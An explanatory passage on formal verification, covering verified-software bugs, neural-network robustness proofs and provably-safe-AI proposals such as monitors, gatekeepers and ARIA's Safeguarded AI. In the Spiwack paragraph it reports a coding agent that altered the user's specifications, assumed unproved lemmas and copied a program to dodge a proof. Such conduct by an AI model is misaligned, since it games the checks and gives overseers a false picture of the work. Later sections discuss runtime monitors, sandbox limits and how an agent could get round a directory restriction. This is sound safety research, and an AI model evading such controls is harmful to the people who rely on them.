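Sceptics can point to faults found after a proof is finished. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a search for faults in a version of zlib, a data-compression library, that had been verified in Lean. The search found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program uses. As quoted on jmason.ie (2026), the post also reports a fault that could stop the program working and attributes it to a missing specification. But it calls the code "remarkably robust" and says that both Claude and a conventional fuzzing tool had great difficulty finding anything wrong. Both faults were outside what the proofs covered, as were those in the human-verified systems.

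The usual reply to the sceptics is that a person can read a specification much faster than the code or the proof. Nobody will read the roughly 180 million lines of proof that, according to RBC-Ukraine, Claude wrote for the fuzz-test theorems. Category Labs' theorem about transaction fees fits in a sentence, although the design behind it is complicated. Accounts on the network must normally keep a reserve, with an exception that depends on their recent requests.

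Short statements rely on definitions, though, and somebody has to read those too. The definitions and specifications for Signal came to about 26,000 lines.

In *Are we formal proofs yet?*, Spiwack (2026) tried writing only the specifications and had an agent write a small program in Rocq that decides whether a logical formula can be true. The main invariant was about 50 lines long, while one proof file had more than 7,000. Spiwack has a doctorate in this field, but he still got the invariant wrong at first, and the agent spent a long time trying to prove it before he found out what was missing. The agent also altered his specifications and assumed lemmas instead of proving them. Once it copied the entire program to avoid proving that a revised version was correct.

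He found that using the agent was much faster than writing the program and its proof by hand, but thought he would have finished sooner by writing only the program. He also had to read the code carefully, because the specification didn't cover how the program should work and the agent tended to write slow code. This weakens the reply to the sceptics, at least for programs where speed matters. He advises keeping the few statements that matter apart from the long proofs, so that a reader notices when the agent changes one.

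Philipp suggests that standards bodies publish formal specifications alongside their written standards. The proof of the SSH program would then have failed, and one careful reading of the specification could serve everyone who implements the standard. The invoicing company would still have to read its own specification, since nobody else uses its contracts.

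## Proving properties of neural networks

A neural network is a program that consists mostly of numbers. In a simple network, each unit multiplies the values from the previous layer by learned numbers, adds them up with one more learned number, and passes on the total if it is positive or 0 if it is not. This last step is the ReLU function, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0. The code that runs the network is very short:

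```
for each layer:
    v := ReLU(W·v + b)
```

Here v is the list of values, and W and b hold the learned numbers (the parameters) for that layer.

Proving that this code does its arithmetic correctly would be easy. The loop runs a fixed number of times, so it terminates, and the proof would need none of the invariants that took up so much of the work on seL4. But the proof would not show whether the network recognises a stop sign. That depends on the parameters, which nobody chose individually. A training program adjusted them until the network gave mostly correct answers on a set of examples. There is also no formal definition of what a stop sign looks like.

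### Small changes to one input

Researchers therefore usually prove a property that doesn't require such a definition. A network is locally robust at an input a if it gives the same answer for every input within a distance ε of a:

```
for all x:  if |x_i − a_i| ≤ ε for every i,  then answer(x) = answer(a)
```

For a picture, each x_i is the brightness of one colour in one pixel. If ε is 1/255, each brightness can go up or down by one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of these values, so around 10¹⁴⁶⁵ pictures lie within this distance. Nobody can test them all, and networks sometimes change their answer after a change too small for a person to notice.

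Local robustness is a weak specification, because a network that labels every input "cat" is locally robust at every input. The property also covers only the neighbourhood of one input, so a proof for one photograph of a stop sign doesn't apply to another.

### Bounds and cases

A network with two units is enough to illustrate the two main ways to prove such a property. Suppose it computes f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) for x between 0 and 2.

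Bound propagation computes a range for each unit from the ranges of the units before it, much as Astrée does for variables in flight software. For f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), with x between 0 and 2, ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2. Since x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting the second range from the first gives −1 to 2 for f. This range is correct but too wide, because it combines the largest value of one unit with the smallest value of the other, and these occur at different values of x.

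The other method splits the problem into cases, according to whether a unit's input is positive or negative. Here the second unit switches at x = 1:

| Case | ReLU(x) | ReLU(x − 1) | f(x) | Range of f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x from 0 to 1 | x | 0 | x | 0 to 1 |
| x from 1 to 2 | x | x − 1 | 1 | 1 |

Within each case the network is an ordinary linear formula, so the range is exact: f lies between 0 and 1.

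These proofs are hard because there can be so many cases. If one unit computes ReLU(x) and another computes ReLU(y), where x and y are separate inputs, each can be on or off independently, which makes four cases. Each further unit with its own input doubles the number, so n units can make 2ⁿ cases, just as n yes/no variables give a circuit 2ⁿ states. Often many of the combinations can't occur, but a solver has to determine which.

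No known method avoids this growth for every network. ReLU units can compute logical operations. For example, if x and y are each 0 or 1, then 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y) is 1 exactly when x or y is 1. A network can therefore encode a large logical formula, and deciding whether its output can reach 1 amounts to deciding whether the formula can be true. That problem is NP-complete, so a fast method for every instance would also yield fast methods for thousands of other problems for which decades of research have found none.

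Better bounds can reduce the number of splits. Modern tools enclose each unit's output between two straight lines instead of giving it a fixed range. For x from 0 to 2, ReLU(x − 1) lies between x − 1 and x/2. ReLU(x) equals x on this interval, so subtracting these bounds from it shows that f lies between x/2 and 1, and so between 0 and 1, without any splitting. In deeper networks the lines fit less well with each layer, so the tools split a unit wherever the bounds are too loose and then recalculate them.

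### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

The first networks of practical interest to be given such proofs were built for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its designers had stored the advice in a table of over 2 GB, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. A prototype replaced the table with 45 networks totaling less than 3 MB. Each network had 300 ReLU units and used five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both aircraft, to score five possible advisories, ranging from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right.

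Earlier specialised tools could handle only 10 to 20 units in a single hidden layer. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) adapted the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear inequalities, to search for an input that breaks the property. The program starts by letting units' outputs disagree with their inputs, then repairs the disagreements one at a time. It splits a unit into two cases only after repairing it five times. Often, after it had split about a tenth of the units, the bounds on the units' values determined which case applied to each of the others.

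Some of the results were as follows:

| Property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold (low scores are best) | proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| In a similar situation, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advisory | proved for 1 network, false for 35 | 23 hours |
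| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | both proved for 42 networks | 11 hours |
| With large vertical separation, one network never advises a strong turn | no answer | – |
| With large vertical separation and "weak left" as the last advisory, one network advises "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | false | 11 hours |

A fault in the property caused the 35 failures. The networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, which the researchers reported was acceptable. The failure in the last row was a real disagreement between the network and the original table, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining. Retraining changes the parameters throughout a network, so any earlier proofs about it must be redone.

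Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness, and the time this took depended heavily on ε, the distance allowed from the input. For one input, they needed 6 seconds to prove robustness for ε = 0.01 and four hours for ε = 0.1. They also tried to prove that any two nearby inputs get similar scores, not just those around one chosen input. This requires comparing two copies of the network, as the seL4 confidentiality proof compared two runs. They succeeded only for small networks.

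Reluplex calculated with rounded numbers, so its answers were not strictly guaranteed. Even together, the ten properties did not imply that an aircraft following the advice would avoid a collision, because that also depends on how both aircraft move.

### The competition results

Since 2020 developers of these tools have met in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. The seventh took place in Lisbon in 2026, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report. The figures below are from the sixth, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe. A problem counts as solved if the tool proves the property or finds an input that breaks it within a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses straight-line bounds and splitting on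 a graphics processor. Its results included these:

| Networks | Parameters | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| CIFAR-100, small pictures in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 129 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet, pictures in 200 classes | 3.6 million | 175 of 200 |
| VGG16, full-size photographs | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Vision transformers, small pictures | 68,000–76,000 | 125 of 200 |

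Tools have become much better at verifying ACAS Xu. Three of them solved all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem, and MathWorks now uses the same task as a worked example for engineers in *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*.

In the main part of the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of 2,699 problems, or 95%. That figure makes the best tools look more capable than they are, since 40% of the problems came from the tiny sentence classifiers. But the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet problems left out pictures for which a simpler method already worked, so those scores understate what the tools can do with ordinary pictures.

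The VGG16 result shows that the number of parameters is a poor measure of difficulty. Some of its 18 problems allow only one pixel to change, so many units can't switch between active and inactive. Similarly, α,β-CROWN solved all 21 problems about image generators with up to 68 million parameters, including some transformers, but only five inputs could vary, each within a small range.

Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, are harder to verify when the whole input can vary. Their attention step computes a weight for each part of the input, then multiplies it by a value that also depends on the input. The result is nonlinear, so splitting ReLU units no longer leaves linear formulas. The two vision transformers in the table had only two and three layers, and their designers had simplified them to make proofs easier. They classified about 60% of ordinary test pictures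 correctly. With ε = 1/255, the winning tool proved local robustness for 62.5% of the chosen pictures, and the next best for 41.5%.

Verifying the sentence classifiers comes closest to checking what a chatbot does. One classifier recognises questions about whether the user is talking to a machine. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the classifier works on those. The property to prove is that the classifier gives the correct answer at every point in a box around several rewordings of a sentence. This was false for 647 of the 1,080 boxes, even though the classifiers had been trained for robustness. However, a point where the classifier is wrong may not correspond to any real sentence, and the proofs don't cover the language model that produced the numbers.

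The tools sometimes gave wrong answers. In one set of 50 problems, every property was false, but the counterexamples were hard to find. NeuralSAT, which came second overall, reported proofs of 12 of these properties, and another tool, CORA, reported proofs of 18. The winner found all 50 counterexamples, but its own team had designed the set. Under the strict scoring rule, NeuralSAT and CORA received points for their wrong answers. Rounding can make a counterexample work on one computer and narrowly fail on another, so the organisers also scored the results with a tolerance of one millionth. The two tools' counts of wrong answers then rose by exactly 12 and 18.

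The competition doesn't yet require tools to produce a proof that another program could check, although Kaulen and colleagues name this as a long-term goal. Until then, the trusted base includes the whole tool.

### A theorem about every input

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved how often a transformer is right over all possible inputs. The transformer had one layer and about 8,300 parameters, and its task was to give the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The researchers trained 151 versions, which were right 99.92% of the time on average.

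The network has only 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, so running it on all of them is a valid proof. To find shorter proofs, the researchers first worked out how the network picks the largest of four numbers. It gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller integer, then copies whatever it attends to. For the input 3, 17, 20, 19, the number 20 gets about three quarters of the attention, so the network outputs 20.

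This explanation lets a proof skip most inputs. Attention produces a weighted average, so if the network gets 3, 17, 20, 19 wrong, it must also get at least one of 3, 3, 20, 19 and 17, 17, 20, 19 wrong. The proof also allows for the least favourable order. It therefore only needs to check inputs with at most three different numbers. A still shorter proof uses the fact that numbers far below the maximum get hardly any attention. It handles them all together by assuming the worst about what the network copies from them.

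| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Treat small numbers together | 2 million | 70.2% |

The networks are equally accurate in every row. The proved figure falls because a shorter proof has to assume the worst case for everything it leaves unexplained. Gross and colleagues found that proofs of the same length tended to give better figures when their explanation fitted the network more closely. These short proofs depended on insight into the networks, whereas De Millo and his co-authors had complained that program proofs give nobody any insight.

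The method's main obstacle is the small irregularities left by training. A hundred random errors of plus or minus 1 usually add up to about 10 in size, but a proof has to allow for 100 unless someone can explain why they cancel. When the researchers simplified several of the network's matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the proof guaranteed practically nothing. Such errors have more chances to build up in a network with many layers.

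*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the method as a way to grade any explanation of a network, because a more accurate explanation supports a better bound. It cites further work on such proofs by Wu et al. (2024) and Jaburi et al. (2025).

### How far this is from a language model

GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters. That is over two million times as many as the vision transformers in the competition and about 20 million times as many as the network that finds the largest of four numbers. Some later models have more than a trillion. GPT-3 reads text in pieces from a vocabulary of about 50,000, so there are about 10⁹⁴ possible inputs of just 20 pieces, too many to check one by one.

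Even with a faster verifier, someone would still have to specify the property to prove. ACAS Xu had a table of correct advice, and the largest of four numbers can be defined in one line. Nobody has a comparable definition of an honest or harmless answer. Local robustness is a poor substitute, because a small change to a text can reverse its meaning. If a patient asked whether to take a medicine with food, and then whether to take it without food, a model that answered "yes" both times would be robust even though one of its answers was wrong.

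## Proposals to guarantee AI safety by proof

Several researchers want to guarantee by proof that advanced AI systems are safe, although nobody can yet define a harmless answer. Most of their proposals involve either proving limits on what the whole system can do or making the AI prove that each action it proposes is acceptable. These proposals don't require a theorem about the billions of parameters in a language model.

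### What verification researchers told MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California group that studies the risks of AI more capable than people, took an early interest in formal verification but warned readers not to expect too much from it. Its *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) gives the example of an encryption system that Michael Rabin published in 1979. Rabin proved that anyone who could break it efficiently could factor very large numbers, which nobody knows how to do quickly. The theorem was true, but it didn't cover attackers who could trick the user into decrypting a chosen message. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that they would find the system much easier to break.

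MIRI still thought that an AI able to improve itself would need a proof, and that without one it "definitely won't work". Most ordinary software became fairly reliable without proof, so it doesn't support so strong a claim. But programmers correct ordinary software after people have used it, which may be impossible with an AI powerful enough to resist correction.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at MIRI, had given another reason in 2005: in a consistent logic, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. Suppose an AI rewrites itself 10,000 times, and each rewrite independently has a 0.1% chance of introducing a dangerous fault. The chance that none of them does is about 1 in 22,000. Machine-checked proofs would remove these independent errors, but a gap in the specification could let a fault through in every rewrite.

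People who had worked on verified systems suggested a more limited approach. Gerwin Klein of the seL4 project described the simplex architecture to MIRI. In this design, a complex controller normally runs a vehicle while a simple one monitors it and takes over if the vehicle nears unsafe limits. Kathleen Fisher, then manager of DARPA's HACMS programme, recommended the same design in her MIRI interview. Engineers would have to verify the monitor, the switch and the backup controller, but not the intelligent main controller.

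Suppose a car travels at no more than 20 metres per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs at most 40 metres to stop. A monitor measures the distance to a stationary obstacle ten times a second, and the car can cover 2 metres between measurements. If the monitor applies the brakes as soon as it measures less than 42 metres, the car stops in time whatever the intelligent controller commands.

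The proof doesn't rely on any facts about that controller, but it does rely on how hard the car can brake. On ice, the car might brake at only 2 metres per second squared, so it would need 100 metres to stop and would hit the obstacle. The design also requires a safe fallback action, such as stopping a car or landing a drone, and a monitor has no such action for an email that has already been sent.

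Engineers have used this approach on real vehicles. MIRI's *André Platzer on Verifying Cyber-Physical Systems* (2014) describes KeYmaera, a tool for proofs about software that controls physical motion. Platzer's group applied it to collisions between trains. A later version generates monitors with proofs, and researchers have used these monitors to constrain programs that learn by trial and error.

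### Five obstacles to verified AI

A verifier needs a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to prove. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, used self-driving cars to explain why all three are difficult for AI. They identified five obstacles:

- Nobody may be able to list every variable that matters in rush-hour traffic, and a model that allows for everything produces too many false alarms.
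- There is no obvious specification for a component that has to recognise people.
- A learning system has a great many parameters and may change as it meets new data.
- Existing tools mostly answer yes or no, while these systems need probabilities and realistic training examples.
- Engineers have no theory for combining learned and ordinary components so that the whole is correct by design.

For the second obstacle, Seshia and his co-authors proposed specifying the whole car instead of the component. "Keep a minimum distance from every object" is much easier to write because it doesn't mention recognition, but the proof still needs an assumption about what the car can detect. If the braking monitor relies on a camera that misses a pedestrian, it has no distance to measure. They would have the car check such assumptions while driving, which here requires another sensor that doesn't miss the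 same people.

### Machines that demand a proof

Omohundro (2013), in *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof*, called proof the best current technique for guaranteeing safety. He and the physicist Max Tegmark went further in *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), arguing that proof is the only path to guaranteed control of an AI more intelligent than people, because no intelligence can prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible.

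Tegmark and Omohundro would begin with proof-carrying code, an idea George Necula developed in the 1990s. A program comes with a proof that it meets a specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. They wanted to extend this to physical machines. For example, if a terrorist group used AI to design a virus, then without the required proofs of safety, processors wouldn't run the AI, DNA synthesisers wouldn't make the virus and drones wouldn't spread it.

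They expected the deployed programs to be ordinary code, since language models looked too messy to verify. AI would discover useful methods, and other tools would extract these from the networks and rewrite them as code. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automatic tool converted it into a Python program, and a proof in Dafny showed that the program adds any numbers correctly. However, addition has a short definition that the program can be checked against, and nobody has extracted a comparable program from a large language model.

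In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro thought the "really hard steps" were writing the code and proving it, while people would keep control of the specification. AI has since made those two steps much easier, as the xv6 and Signal proofs show. They were less convincing about specifications. They thought it "quite easy" to state formally that nobody can enter a computer without valid credentials, but that requirement doesn't exclude a thief with a stolen password. A Spectre attack might also reveal the password, because a proof rules out attacks only on machines that match its model.

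### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) brought several such proposals together. Its seventeen co-authors include Tegmark, Omohundro, Seshia and Clark Barrett, one of Reluplex's developers. The paper starts from the weakness of testing, which can miss rare failures and may not resemble later use. For example, a self-driving car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of completing a million-mile test without a failure.

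Their approach has three components. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier establishes something like this:

```
for every world w that the world model allows:
    the chance that the AI violates the safety specification in w
    is at most p
```

When p = 0, this is an ordinary proof. Otherwise, society has to choose p, ideally by collective deliberation. The structure resembles Parnas and Madey's condition, with the world model replacing NAT and the safety specification replacing REQ.

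Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model, 0–5 | no model, only assumptions hidden in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Specification, 0–7 | none | 3: handwritten rules for limited properties | everything people might want, in all contexts |
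| Verifier, 0–10 | no quantitative guarantee | 4: automated search for failures, without looking inside the system | a proved bound with a proof short enough for people to check |

They want a verifier at level 8 or above, where even an incomplete search has to show how much it leaves uncovered. But a high level in one component doesn't make up for a low level in another. A level 9 proof about a learned simulator, which is only a level 1 world model, gives a reliable bound only on what happens in the simulator.

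People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing for a whole range of human behaviour and proving that the AI is safe for all of it, as seL4's proof does with users' programs. This works for a kernel because it can refuse any request, but it can make a self-driving car useless. A car travelling at 20 metres per second takes four seconds to stop, and a sprinter covers roughly 40 metres in that time. To be safe whatever pedestrians do, the car would have to slow down for anyone within about 40 metres of its path.

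The paper's examples of specifications become less formal as they become more ambitious. For translating a program from C to Rust, the specification is that the two programs are equivalent and the new one lacks certain security faults. For a medical AI, the paper gives the goal of using a model of the human body to diagnose diseases "precisely" and recommend effective treatment, which somebody would still have to turn into a specification.

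### Dickson's objections and the replies

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objected that formal verification works on fully specified systems of rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology don't have complete sets of rules. Even with such rules, he added, nobody could collect sufficiently accurate data about the starting conditions. He thought engineers had known this for decades, and was puzzled that leading advocates mostly dismissed it.

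Another critic said in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that some proposals in biology would require about a thousand years of progress. We don't yet know what much of our own RNA does, so we can't prove that a new molecule won't interfere with it.

Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They think current physics is accurate enough for everything an AI is likely to do, but concede that even a perfect model of it wouldn't show whether a molecule is toxic. That also depends on facts about human cells, which people have to learn by observation. For this reason they want the world model to include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ:

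| ε | 1,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000,000 | 99.999% | 99% |

The formula is correct, but somebody has to estimate ε from past observations, so the guarantee is open to the same objection as testing, that the future may differ from the past. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations.

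Some proponents argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't follow, because the AI only has to predict the results of the one plan it carries out, while a proof of safety has to cover every plan it might choose. The AI's knowledge may also be in a form that nobody can audit.

Their best reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Reviewers can then look for weak assumptions, a benefit Murray and van Oorschot valued in seL4's proof. This supports writing assumptions down, but it doesn't show that the resulting bound will be good enough to rely on. Tegmark compares AI with medicines, which companies can't sell without quantitative evidence of safety. Regulators get that evidence mainly from trials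 on patients, so the comparison supports requiring quantitative evidence more than requiring proof.

The proponents also recommend starting with narrow tasks. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a machine that nobody can log in to without the right credentials and a DNA synthesiser that can't make certain pathogens. These avoid most of Dickson's objections, because a list of forbidden sequences is easy to specify, but a proof wouldn't cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list.

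### One directory, or no harm at all

Proving that an AI agent never causes harm is much harder than proving that its process never writes outside a given directory.

| | Never writes outside this directory | Never causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| What to specify | which files the agent may change, and which processes belong to it | who matters, what counts as harm, over what period and compared with what |
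| What to model | the operating system's file operations | people's bodies and decisions, markets, and other people's software |
| What to trust | the hardware, the initial settings, the proof checker and any unproved part of the operating system | all of these, plus the world model, its data and the definition of harm |

The specification for the first promise has to refer to the files themselves and not their names. Suppose the agent may write only in `/work`. A filter that accepts any name beginning with `/work/` would accept `/work/../home/notes`, but the two dots mean "go up one level", so this is the file `/home/notes`. The specification must also cover any process the agent starts. It doesn't have to describe the language model, because the theorem can cover every request the agent could make. Klein described to MIRI a similar filter, which refuses writes to a log file, and considered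 it easy to prove correct.

Harm is difficult to define even when all the outcomes are known. Suppose that 20 of every 100 patients with a disease die without treatment. If an AI prescribes a drug, only 5 die, but one of those 5 would have lived without it. The AI can prescribe the drug if the rule is that it must not increase total deaths, but not if it must never cause a death or leave any patient worse off than if it had done nothing. Nobody can observe which patient the drug killed. Mathematicians can state each rule precisely once they have a model of the disease, but they can't tell a hospital which one to choose.

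For an agent that can send messages and spend money, the world model would also have to cover how everyone who receives a message might react. Parnas made the same objection to missile defence, where no specification could include decoys that the enemy hadn't yet invented.

A guarantee that an agent's process writes only inside `/work` does not guarantee that files elsewhere are safe from the agent. The agent can write a harmful script there and persuade somebody to run it. The script then deletes that person's other files, although the agent's own process has written only where it was allowed to.

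### ARIA's change of course

The largest test of these ideas has been Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that started in mid-2024. Dalrymple (2023) proposed it before the joint paper. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* stated a belief that people could eventually build auditable models that "comprehensively capture" the physical and social conditions for human flourishing. The programme aimed to show that AI could do economically valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks those guarantees.

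DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) lists a call to give one founding team £18 million for the machine-learning part of the programme. ARIA stopped the selection shortly before applications closed. In an interview published by ARIA (2025), the programme's leaders said they would probably have chosen nobody, because they now expected ordinary AI progress to provide many of the needed capabilities soon.

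Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, published the new plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. It moves the £18 million to tools for modelling and proof. She also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before. The programme's first applications are in cybersecurity, where she cites HACMS as evidence that verified components can work. ARIA invited proposals on 20 May (*Safeguarded AI*, 2026) and later said on its funding page, *Safeguarded AI*, that it expected to support only a small number. In August ARIA moved the programme's research area into a broader one called Trust Everything, Everywhere.

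ARIA has funded work on theory, software, ways for people to review specifications, and the social choices behind them. Ammann presents the resulting toolkit largely as a set of goals, such as letting many agents work on one proof at once and storing "certificates" for systems that contain neural networks. A certificate can be a quantity that falls at every step, like the variant of a loop. If a controller halves the error in a room's temperature every minute, the square of the error falls to a quarter of its previous value each minute, so the temperature must approach its target. AI can search for such a quantity, and a small program can check it, much as CompCert checks the output of its unproved register allocator.

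The programme runs until the end of 2027, so it is too early to judge the tools. The change of course is little evidence of whether proofs about the wider world are possible, because ARIA attributed it to the speed of AI progress and the politics of gatekeepers. But ARIA has chosen its next applications in areas where software already has usable specifications. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs, and the history of software verification supports her view.

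### Proving the software around the model

A more modest approach is to leave the model unproved and verify the ordinary programs that limit it. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) recommended building AI on verified foundations such as seL4, though it also expressed hope for proofs about the AI's own design. Most of the tools for this approach already exist. A verified kernel can isolate an agent from other programs, and a language like Cedar can define what the agent may do. The agent can also supply proofs with the code it writes.

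CRA's *The Surprising Security Benefits of End-to-End Formal Proofs* (2018) argues that modest specifications can greatly improve security if the proofs cover both hardware and software and account for time. In *The Great Security Update*, a podcast from The Cognitive Revolution (2025), Fisher and Byron Cook of Amazon discuss using such proofs to protect critical infrastructure from attacks that use AI.

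This protection doesn't depend on the model's intentions. A more capable agent may find more ways to attack the kernel, but none of them will work if the theorem and its assumptions hold. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* points out that a proof rules out differences between the program and its specification, but attackers can still exploit differences between the specification and the real world, as well as side channels such as timing.

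A company might have an agent pay its bills and use a verified program to restrict it to listed suppliers and payments of at most $500. The agent could still send one supplier $5,000 in ten payments, so the company adds a daily limit of $1,000. The company can then lose at most $1,000 a day, even if an attacker controls the agent completely. This guarantee is useful and requires no definition of harm. But the company has to pay a $3,000 bill over three days, and raising the limit would also raise the possible loss.

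The proof also can't show whether the supplier delivered the goods. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) proposes that people check the question and leave the answer to the verifier. Here, someone has to decide which suppliers to list and how much to risk, and either the agent or a person still has to judge whether each bill is genuine.

These limits protect only the computers that use them. Anyone who steals a model or downloads a publicly released one can run it without the verified kernel or the payment program. To prevent this, Tegmark and Omohundro proposed a worldwide standard under which powerful hardware would run only programs that come with a safety proof. Such a standard would need the kind of international agreement that ARIA no longer expects in time.
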